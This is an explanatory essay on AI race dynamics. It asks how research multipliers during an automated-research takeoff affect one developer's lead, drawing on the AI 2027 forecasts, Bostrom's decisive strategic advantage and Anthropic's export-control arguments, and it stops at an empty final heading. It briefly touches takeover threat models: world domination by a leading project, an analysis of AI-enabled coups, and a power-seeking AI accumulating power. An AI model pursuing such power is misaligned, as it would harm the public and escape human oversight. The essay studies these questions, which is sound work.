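# How compounding research speedups turn a small head start into a decisive AI lead

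## What a lead in AI is and how research speedups change it

A lead in artificial intelligence is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Developers now use their AI systems to help build the next ones, so the developer with the better AI may also do research faster. A head start of a few months could grow into a very large one without further luck. Forecasters, economists and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

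Suppose two laboratories stand three months apart. In January the leader finishes an AI that makes its research go five times as fast. The follower, working at the ordinary pace, will have an equally good system in April. By April the leader has done fifteen months' worth of ordinary research, and the follower has just reached the point where the leader stood in January. (These are made-up numbers, with a constant speedup to keep the sum easy.)

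The gap between the two has grown from three months of ordinary research to fifteen, but the leader is still only three months ahead in calendar time, because it left the follower's present position three months ago. With its own fivefold speedup, the follower may reach the leader's current position by July. It may take until autumn if it has fewer chips and gets less out of an equally good AI, or only until May if it can copy what the leader did.

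### Why automated research improves algorithms first

AI improves when developers use more computing power to train and run models, or when they find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. It counts both gradual reductions in training cost and changes of paradigm, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models, as algorithmic progress.

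An AI that does research could in principle help with both, but at very different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, the laboratory uses them to train a new model, and that model looks for still better methods. Each cycle takes about three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model, or less if the laboratory only fine-tunes an existing one. If AI designs better chips instead, manufacturers must fit the designs into their factories and then produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. If AI and robots build more chip factories, the delay is years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, concentrates on software because a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once.

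Software research is also probably the first of these jobs that AI can take over completely, because all of it happens on computers and laboratories can generate the training data from their own work. Chip design depends on knowledge that engineers at other companies pass on through apprenticeship. So during a three-month lead, a laboratory's AI can change its algorithms substantially but can barely change its stock of chips. The chips still matter because the experiments run on them.

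How long the software loop could keep accelerating by itself is much less clear. It keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort more than doubles the resulting efficiency. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of continued acceleration at about 50%. If the true figure is below one, research speeds up sharply when it is automated, but the speedup then fades, and a leader gains correspondingly less from automating first.

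### The research multiplier and the four milestones

The speedup is usually measured with what the AI Futures Project calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier", or research multiplier for short. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a laboratory makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fuller definition compares the leading project with an imaginary copy that may not use AI from after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic work. Neither project may add much computing power. If the copy needs five weeks to do what the real project does in one, the multiplier is 5.

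The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much smaller than the productivity figures that laboratories tend to quote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, which the company says almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a poll of 130 of its research staff that March, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Yet Anthropic put its overall research and development speedup "well short of" two. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers these figures consistent because research depends on computing power as well as labour, and faster researchers still share the same chips. METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5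 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. In an example from the AI Futures Project, human research halves the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, the AI runs into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. A leader with an enormous multiplier can therefore reach those limits and stall while the follower narrows the gap.

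The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and supplies half of all progress, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 5 makes it 3 times as fast. These overall speedups come from simple arithmetic, not from the forecast.

To describe how the multiplier might rise, Kokotajlo and Lifland set out four milestones and guessed a value for each.

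| Milestone | In plain words | Forecast multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's whole job, including the choice of experiments, on the same terms | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | 250 |
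| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The full definitions are stricter than the plain descriptions. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. A superintelligent AI researcher is "vastly better" than the company's best researcher when, on a logarithmic scale of research skill, it is twice as far above that person as that person is above the median one.

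The takeoff is the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence. To estimate its length, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long each step would take human researchers without AI help or more computing power. They then ran a simulation in which the multiplier rises during the takeoff. They guessed that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take humans about four years, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already qualifies. With AI speedups, the four years shrink to roughly 0.3 calendar years. Their median estimate for the whole takeoff was about one year, with very wide uncertainty. In December 2025 they added that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and published a newer model.

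### Three measures of a lead

Someone who calls a laboratory "six months ahead" could mean several things. The lead in months is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The capability gap is the distance between the two at one moment, measured in units of progress rather than time. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes all three in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of an international pause in AI development, and calls the lead in months "calendar lag".

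Two accelerating cars show how one of the first two measures can grow while the other stays the same. The cars are identical and leave the same gate three seconds apart, each gaining two metres per second of speed every second. Ten seconds after the first car sets off, it has gone 100 metres and the second has gone 49, so they are 51 metres apart. After a minute, they are 351 metres apart. But the second car still passes every point on the road three seconds after the first. The distance between them grows because, as the cars speed up, they cover more road in those three seconds.

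If the first car stopped, the second would catch up three seconds later, so in this case catch-up time equals the lead. That depends on the cars being identical and on the second getting no help from the first, and neither condition fits AI laboratories very well. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is progress it makes because the leader got there first. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower therefore has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own slow research.

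For a follower that kept pace before the halt and whose own research speed is constant, catch-up time divided by the lead in months comes to

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. As u falls towards zero the ratio falls to 1, as with the cars. At u ≈ 3.9 it is 2, and a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Gan took both the six and the twelve months as assumptions, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and inferred from them that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. So the model gives a good reason why the two measures can differ by a factor of two, and no evidence that they do.

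Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lead. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Catch-up time can change even when the capability gap doesn't. If the leader and follower both pause capability research for two years but keep adding chips, a follower that then broke the pause would need 5.7 months to close the same gap, down from twelve at the start of the pause.

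### Bostrom's comparison

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) whether such an explosion might "propel one project so far ahead of all others" that it could dictate the future, and this became the standard form of the question. Such a project would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". How large a lead this requires is a separate question. Sotala suggests in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a fairly small edge in one field, such as biological warfare, might be enough.

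As a first approximation, Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with the usual gap between projects. (Takeoff in his book starts from roughly human-level AI, not from the superhuman coder.) If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far enough ahead to dominate. For durations in between, either outcome is possible. To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War. The runner-up was one month behind in putting a human in space, 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, and 60 months behind, the longest gap, on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. *The polarity problem*, a later philosophical paper, compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI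 accumulates power with the lag before the next such system.

Bostrom worked an example of the in-between case, in which takeoff lasts a year and the leader enters it six months before its rival. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the AI itself contributes most of the work of improving it, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the follower does not reach the crossover until month 15. Although the two takeoffs overlap and the lead stays at six months, people are still doing most of the work of improving the follower's AI when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom judged that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. His assumptions are close to the later forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, which has a median takeoff of about a year, and to the AI Futures Project's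 scenario, in which rivals are three to nine months behind.

Many people found this unrealistic. In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo paraphrased their objection that sudden jumps in technology are rare, that innovations spread through trade and theft, and that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader. The post argued that a decisive advantage was still possible, but a few months later Kokotajlo found one of its key arguments "importantly flawed", as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains.

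Bostrom's example assumes that a six-month lead stays six months long as research speeds up, but there are three views on whether it would. The first is that the lead stays the same length in months while the capability gap grows. On that basis alone, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats a winner-take-all outcome as more likely once AI improves itself. The second is that the lead lengthens, because better AI gives the leader advantages that the follower will not have when it reaches the same point. The research institute RAND describes feedback loops of this kind between capability, deployment and reinvestment. The third is that the lead shrinks, because a follower can copy the leader's methods, steal its models or train its own models on their outputs, and so does not have to repeat the leader's research.

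## The view that the lead stays the same in months while the capability gap grows

Kokotajlo came to this view by finding the flaw in his 2019 post on soft takeoff, which held that a leader who keeps its discoveries secret pulls further ahead over time. In a later review, he still held that the capability gap grows, but withdrew the claim that the lead in months grows too.

### Kokotajlo's 2019 argument

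The post for AI Impacts starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted the prediction and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then.

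That left the problem of how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world combined would surely be innovating faster. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project makes innovations at some rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything that is public. As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secrets, and five rivals have 60 different secrets each. The rivals hold 300 secrets between them, but each rival can use only 1,060 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more innovations helps a project innovate faster, the leader also adds secrets faster than any rival does, so it pulls further ahead of the second-best project even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster.

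Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its secrets for long enough. Leakers and spies would still be people working inside human institutions, so leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research had sped up. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its best technology at once to cover its costs, since investors already accept years of losses at AI companies.

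The post ends with a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet". One of them is a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months midway through. By then, according to the post, six months is like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. This seems to be a mistake, because half a year at 10 to 100 times that pace equals 5 to 50 years. With the corrected figures, a six-month lead reaches the 30-year benchmark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

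### The "big mistake"

Commenters attacked the claim that the lead would last, but Kokotajlo thought none of them had found its real flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the post had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. The benchmark of 0.3 to 3 years was in clock time, but the toy model showed only that the lead in ideas would grow.

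The review restates the model so that a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose every project shares none of its ideas, the leader has 100 ideas and the follower has 10, and each project's stock doubles every year. (The 100 and the 10 come from an example in the review; the doubling time is made up.) The follower needs about 3.3 years to reach 100 ideas, and by then the leader has 1,000. The lead has grown from 90 ideas to 900, but it is still about 3.3 years.

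When innovation is faster, a given stock of secrets gives a project a shorter lead. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secrets to be a year ahead. If all projects keep their discoveries secret, the leader's stock of secrets grows just enough to offset this, and the lead stays the same length. According to the review, some projects will probably share theirs, and shared discoveries speed up every project, which shortens the lead in time.

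One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world wouldn't depend on the lead in ideas anyway. "Maybe", Kokotajlo replied, and called the original model "a bit janky". It made domination depend on the lead in time, but assumed that the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up, which is close to counting ideas indirectly. Kokotajlo thought a better model would use ideas directly, and that it would be a striking confirmation if the lead conquerors needed, in years, had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. Nobody in the discussion had such data.

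If domination requires a fixed lead in months, a leader who stays three months ahead gets no closer to it as research speeds up. But if it requires a fixed lead in ideas, three months may be too little at today's pace and more than enough a year into the takeoff, when each month of research produces more ideas.

### Why the lead keeps its length

The result holds well beyond Kokotajlo's toy model. Measure a laboratory's position by how much human-only research it has behind it, in months. A laboratory at position p has a research multiplier m(p), so it advances by m(p) months' worth of human-only research in each calendar month. The calendar time it needs to get from position a to position b is

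∫ dp / m(p), taken from a to b

The time a laboratory needs is the sum of each small stretch of research divided by the laboratory's multiplier at that point. This sum doesn't depend on the other laboratory's position. If both laboratories have the same multiplier at the same position, they need the same time for every stretch, so a follower that passes one point L months after the leader will pass every later point L months after it too. This holds even if the multiplier rises, jumps or falls, because the follower will meet the same change L months later.

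A commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked what happens if ideas get harder to find as a field advances. The lead in months still stays the same, because both laboratories slow down at the same points in their research.

The capability gap is whatever the leader has done in the last L months:

gap = L × the leader's average multiplier over those L months

At a steady research multiplier of 5, a three-month lead equals 15 months of human-only research. The same lead equals about 6 years at a multiplier of 25 and about 62 years at 250. In each case the follower needs three months to cover the same ground, because it will have the same multiplier when it reaches that stage.

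A gap that grows in absolute terms need not grow in proportion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, makes this distinction for national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size, however many trillions of dollars the difference comes to. Davidson argues that AI could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The example in the piece is the hyperbolic equation

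Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. A larger economy then grows faster in percentage terms, and its share of world output climbs towards 100%.

The lead in time doesn't change under this equation either, because every economy that obeys it with the same k follows the same curve, and a smaller one is further back. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite output at some date, which no real economy could reach, but the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's grows as the leader approaches that date. When the leader is T months away from it and the follower is L months behind the leader, the leader is (T + L) / T times as large. With a three-month lead, it is 1.25 times as large a year before the date and 4 times as large a month before.

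A forecast that one project will leave the others far behind doesn't have to assume that its lead in months will grow. A constant lead would be enough if capabilities improved quickly enough. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, forecasts that the leading project could gain a "huge capabilities advantage" over its rivals once AI surpasses human experts at AI research.

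### A three-month lead through the AI 2027 takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast gives enough numbers to follow two laboratories through a whole takeoff. Besides the four multipliers and the four human-only years for the first step, it gives median estimates of 19 human-only years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher and another 95 to get from there to superintelligence.

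The steps get longer partly because the later milestones are further apart in skill and partly because research gets harder. To estimate the middle step, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of accumulated research effort improves AI researchers by the same factor. They guessed that it would take 10 years of accumulated effort to automate the company's median researcher and 15 years, or 1.5 times as much, to reach the superhuman AI researcher. The next jump in skill is by definition twice as large, so it multiplies the required effort by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, to about 34 years, 19 more than before. For the last step they used the same method, with a median jump 1.5 times as large as this one.

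Between milestones their multiplier rises exponentially, which means that each equal portion of the research raises it by the same percentage. Halfway through the step from 5 to 25 it is about 11, not 15. A step that would take humans H months, during which the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, then takes

H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar months. For the first step this is 48 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 4.8 months. The second takes 3.6 months and the third 1.9, so the leader gets from superhuman coder to superintelligence in 10.3 months. These results, and those below for the two laboratories, are calculations from the forecast's median inputs and do not appear in the forecast itself. Its own simulation gave medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the three steps, or roughly 3.6, 3.6 and 1.9 months. The first is shorter mainly because the simulation includes the 15% chance that this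 step takes no time at all.

Now add a follower that is identical in every way and three months behind.

| Leader reaches | Month | Leader's multiplier | Follower's multiplier | Capability gap in human-only research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 3.1 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 8.3 | 250 | 29 | 18 years |
| Superintelligence | 10.3 | 2,000 | 67 | 106 years |

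The first two gaps are well below the 6 and 62 years that a steady multiplier would give, because the leader has only just reached a multiplier of 25 or 250 and worked more slowly for most of the preceding three months. So multiplying a lead by the leader's current speed overstates the gap while that speed is still rising.

When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is more than seven months into the 10.3 months it needs to get there, but it has done only 12 of the required 118 years' worth of research. It does the remaining 106 years' worth in three months because its research speed multiplier rises from 67 to 2,000 along the way. At a constant 67x, the same research would take 19 months, so anyone extrapolating from the follower's speed at that moment would greatly overestimate the time it has left.

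The length of the lead makes little difference to the final gap. With a lead of one month instead of three, the follower is 70 human-only years short when the leader finishes, and with six months it is 115 years short. The leader does 95 of the 118 years in the last 1.9 months, so a follower more than two months behind has not begun that step when the leader finishes. A longer lead does give the leader more time before the follower also finishes, which on these assumptions is one, three or six months.

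These gaps depend on guesses, and the guess for the last step is extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for it runs from 2.4 years to a million. Using 2.4 years instead of 95, with everything else unchanged, reduces the gap at the finish from 106 years to 20, but the follower still arrives three months after the leader.

If the leader's multiplier stays at 2,000 for those three months, it does another 500 years' worth of human-only research before the follower reaches superintelligence. But if the leader has already reached the limits of what better software can do, the follower closes the gap completely.

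Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much that second case would help a follower in a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Davidson thought that trailing countries would have roughly equal AI once the software explosion ended, and could catch up if robots and factories were still going to expand for years. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion and to be so fast that a leader six months ahead would already hold more than half of the world's useful economic capacity. Davidson replied that the stock of physical capital would need to double in under three months, soon after the software explosion ended, and that it was hard to know whether this would happen.

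They were much closer on the size of the gap. Kokotajlo estimated that a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace is like a 50-year lead in military technology, using the same multiplication as before. Kokotajlo also estimated, by eye from the AI 2027 curves, that the leader's multiplier late in the takeoff would be about 100 times that of a project six months behind. The median path above gives a similar ratio of about 115 (2,000 against 17).

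Davidson converted the six months into effective compute, the computing power needed to reach the same capability with the old algorithms. The gap was about a factor of a million. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Davidson considered this a far bigger advantage than the United States had held over China in the previous 70 years.

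In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that actual progress is at about 70 to 90% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Its newer model also accounts for the time it takes to train an AI before a software improvement has an effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lower multipliers would shrink the gaps in the table, but if the training delay is the same for both laboratories, the lead stays at three months.

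### What if the follower is not equal?

In 2026, two people on an online forum briefly argued over a graph in which leads stay constant in calendar time while technological progress accelerates. One thought the graph got too little attention and was one of the most elegant arguments that a decisive strategic advantage is likely in competition between countries. They also worried that AI policy had not prepared for this, since problems of long-term competition might all arrive in a very short period after AI research is automated. The other called the graph speculation, saying it showed a growing gap only because its creator arbitrarily assumed that leads stay the same length. For example, AI might make it much easier to steal a rival's code, model weights and training data than to protect them, which would shrink the lead.

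The second participant also asked whether there was good reason to think that whatever puts one country ahead today would keep it the same number of months ahead when both work much faster. The first conceded that justifying this assumption was the harder task and didn't try to do so in that exchange.

The derivation above partly justifies assuming a constant lead, because it gives a reason to expect one if the laboratories have the same multiplier at the same position and get no help from each other. But neither the derivation nor the AI 2027 multipliers can show that real laboratories meet those conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier using the researchers and computing power of the fictional leading company, so that the same AI always has the same multiplier. A company with the same AI but half the chips would therefore be assigned the leader's multiplier, even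 though its research would be slower in practice.

Outside help that arrives on a particular date would also change the lead in months. If both laboratories receive better chips in the same month, the follower gets them at an earlier stage of its research than the leader did. It can then complete the next stage faster than the leader did, which shortens the lead a little. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast avoids this complication by assuming no growth in training compute.

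Much therefore depends on why the follower is behind. A laboratory that started three months late, and is otherwise as good as the leader, fits the derivation exactly and should stay three months late. One that is behind because it has fewer chips takes longer to make each advance, so its delay would keep growing. A third might stay three months behind for years because it needs about that long to copy each of the leader's advances. From the outside it looks just like the late starter, but if the leader's research went 250 times as fast, the copier's delay would stay at three months only if copying still took three months.

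## The view that the lead itself lengthens

A shortage of chips can make a follower's delay grow at any pace of progress. People who expect leads to lengthen during a takeoff argue that automation will make such disadvantages matter more, and that being ahead will bring further advantages.

### Why a follower might be slower at the same stage

When AI does the research, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best AI and another 25% to run experiments. A rival with the same AI and half as many chips could run only half as many copies and half as many experiments.

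Today a company can make up for some of this by hiring excellent people, but that helps less as AI takes over the research. If OpenBrain's human researchers left in June 2027, its research would slow by half. By September, those researchers can barely follow what the AI is doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme comparison from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown. If one company employed all the most brilliant people in the world but had a hundredth of the computing power, there would probably be less progress than now. This comparison doesn't show how much a company would slow down with half the chips. It could drop its least promising experiments first and lose less than half its speed.

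Being first can also help a company progress faster. When the leader reached a given capability, it had the best product on the market. By the time the follower reaches that capability, customers can buy something better, so the follower earns less from an equally capable AI and learns less from its users. It has less money for chips than the leader had at that stage, even if the two companies started out equal.

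This route through sales and investment is slow, because new chip factories take years to build. It would add little to the lead during a ten-month takeoff, unless the leader could obtain existing chips. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

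### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, k, is the follower's own research speed divided by the leader's when both are at the same capability. Suppose the follower reaches some starting point L months after the leader, and the leader needs T months to get from there to a later milestone. The follower needs T/k months for the same stretch. It therefore reaches the milestone this many months after the leader:

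L + T × (1/k − 1)

If k is 1, the second term is zero and the lead stays at L. If k is 0.5, the follower falls another month behind for every month of the leader's research.

Under the median inputs of the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the leader takes 10.3 months to get from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The table shows what happens to a follower that reaches superhuman coder three months after the leader. These figures are calculated from the forecast's inputs, and the speed ratios are assumptions.

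| Speed ratio k | Follower's AI when the leader finishes | Capability gap at that moment, in human-only research | Follower reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As good as the leader's at a multiplier of 67 | 106 years | 3 months after the leader |
| 0.8 | As good as the leader's at a multiplier of 34 | 112 years | 5.6 months after |
| 0.5 | As good as the leader's at a multiplier of 13 | 116 years | 13 months after |

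The capability gap hardly depends on k, because even an equally fast follower still has most of the research to do when the leader finishes. But k does affect how long the leader is the only one with superintelligence. That period is three months if the follower is equally fast and more than a year if it is half as fast.

When the leader finishes, the half-speed follower is where the leader was about 6.6 months earlier. The follower still has to cover the remaining distance at half speed, so the lead grows to 13 months by the time it finishes. In general, the lead grows by 1 − k months per calendar month, where k is the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's. It can therefore never grow faster than one month per month, even if the follower stops completely.

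The research multipliers affect the follower's delay only through T, the time the leader takes to finish. If every multiplier in the forecast were twice as high, the leader would finish in 5.1 months and the half-speed follower would arrive about 8 months later instead of 13. If the takeoff took three years, the same follower would arrive 39 months after the leader. So a faster takeoff shortens the delay, although more research then gets done in each month of it.

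A low speed ratio should already be visible before the takeoff. A follower with a k of 0.5 and no outside help falls another year behind for every year of the leader's research, whether or not AI is doing any of it. If a rival has worked for years and is only three months behind, either it is about as fast as the leader or it has been copying. For the lead to start lengthening at the takeoff, something has to change. Perhaps copying becomes harder, or chips start to matter more because AI is replacing the people who had kept the follower competitive.

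However, k compares the two companies at the same capability, not on the same date. Suppose the follower always has half as many chips as the leader, but both companies double their chips every year. A follower one year behind then has as many chips at each level of capability as the leader had at that level. If speed depends only on chips, the follower's k is 1 and the lead settles at a year.

Chip growth of this kind would also shorten the 13-month lead in the table. If research speed were proportional to chips and the leader still took 10.3 months, the follower's k would start at about 0.59 and rise to 0.78, and the follower would reach superintelligence about 7.6 months after the leader. The 13-month figure therefore depends on the follower being unable to use the extra time to add chips.

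### The race between OpenBrain and DeepCent

AI 2027 includes a race between OpenBrain and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government then brings the country's best researchers into a single project led by DeepCent. China also steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. At that point China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it used by DeepCent, and OpenBrain has 20%.

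In the scenario, DeepCent's AIs give it a research multiplier of 10 in August, compared with 25 for the United States. A constant two-month lead produces this gap when research is accelerating. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so a follower with as many chips and a two-month delay would also have a multiplier of 10 in August. The gap is therefore not evidence that a shortage of chips slows the follower's research.

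The scenario also puts DeepCent at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It is tempting to take this as a k of 0.5, but it compares the two companies on the same date, when OpenBrain has the better AI. On any given date,

follower's pace / leader's pace = k × (multiplier of the follower's AI / multiplier of the leader's AI)

With equal chips, DeepCent would work at 10/25, or 40%, of OpenBrain's pace. If its shortage of chips also halved its speed, it would work at 20%. The scenario's figure of 50% matches the ratio of the two companies' chips, but it is too high to fit the multipliers if "pace" means algorithmic progress. The two-month delay alone is more than enough to explain why DeepCent would work at half OpenBrain's pace.

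DeepCent's shortage of chips would lengthen OpenBrain's lead later. OpenBrain goes from its June position to superintelligence in six months, by December 2027. DeepCent reaches the June position in August. At OpenBrain's speed, it would have superintelligence in February 2028, still two months behind. With a k of 0.8, it would be three and a half months behind. With a k of 0.5, it would need twelve months and finish in August 2028, eight months behind. These finish dates for DeepCent are calculations and not part of the scenario. If OpenBrain took over the other American data centres, it would have five times as many chips as DeepCent. DeepCent would then need five months to match each month of OpenBrain's research, if speed were proportional to chips.

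AI 2027 predicts that, with tighter export controls on chips, the American lead is more likely to grow than to shrink. In its story, however, DeepCent is still two months behind in both September and October. With a k of 0.5, it would have been three months behind by then, though rounding could easily hide the difference. The story therefore illustrates how a chip shortage could lengthen a lead, but its stated dates for those months fit a constant lead at least as well as a growing one.

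### A "durable lead in AI itself"

Some people in AI companies and national security circles believe that automated research makes a lead permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this belief part of the "dominance doctrine". As the paper describes it, once progress depends only on how good each side's AI is at research, any gap in capabilities can only grow, and ever faster, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

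The first half of that reasoning also holds if the lead stays the same length in months. The follower never catches up only if its research is slower than the leader's was at the same stage, or if the leader uses its temporary superiority to stop it.

This distinction helps clarify several statements that Amadori and colleagues collect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far beyond it. This requires a large capability gap at one moment, but the lead doesn't have to lengthen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage", without specifying how. An Anthropic pitch deck for investors, reported on by TechCrunch, went further and predicted that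 the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Pistillo and colleagues attribute a similar expectation to AI companies in general. To support their claim that an early lead in the competition between these companies could become permanent, they report that the companies expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. The quotation comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May about competition between the United States and China. There, the advantage that compounds is the lead in computing power that the United States and its allies have over China. The passage makes no claim about one American company's lead over another.

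This changes the argument because an early start sets L, which doesn't grow by itself, while a larger stock of chips lowers k, which makes the lead grow. Responding to the worry that export controls will push Chinese companies to invent better algorithms, Anthropic argued that better algorithms also come from computing power, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI takes over research.

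Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but it thinks they lack chips and the money to buy them. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls.

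The paper puts the current American lead at several months or more and suggests that stricter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. As a rough check, suppose the lead was six months in May 2026. For it to reach 12 months by mid-2028, Chinese laboratories would have to advance at about three quarters of the American speed at the same stage. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to advance at little more than a quarter of that speed. If speed were proportional to chips, an 11-to-1 American advantage throughout would produce a lead of about 29 months. Anthropic's range is therefore possible if speed depends heavily on chips but less than proportionally, though the higher end requires Chinese progress to slow dramatically within two years.

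In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill called Amodei's view that self-improving AI could secure the American lead "non-obvious". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, made a more detailed case in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls may give China time and reason to build its own advanced chip industry.

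In terms of the formula, Ding's objection is that k may not stay low for long. A longer race gives a slower follower more time to fall behind, but also more time to fix what slows it down. Anthropic sees little sign that China's chip industry will catch up, and notes that Beijing was already spending heavily on it before the controls began. Anthropic's assumption of a fixed shortage seems reasonable over the ten months of a fast takeoff, but is much more doubtful over ten years.

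Ding also argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies and armies, and expects AI to need similar adjustments. For example, three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. Slow adoption of this kind would hold back the economic returns from a lead more than it would hold back research inside a single company. A reader replied that the essay does not take seriously the possibility of very rapid improvement through AI research.

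### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

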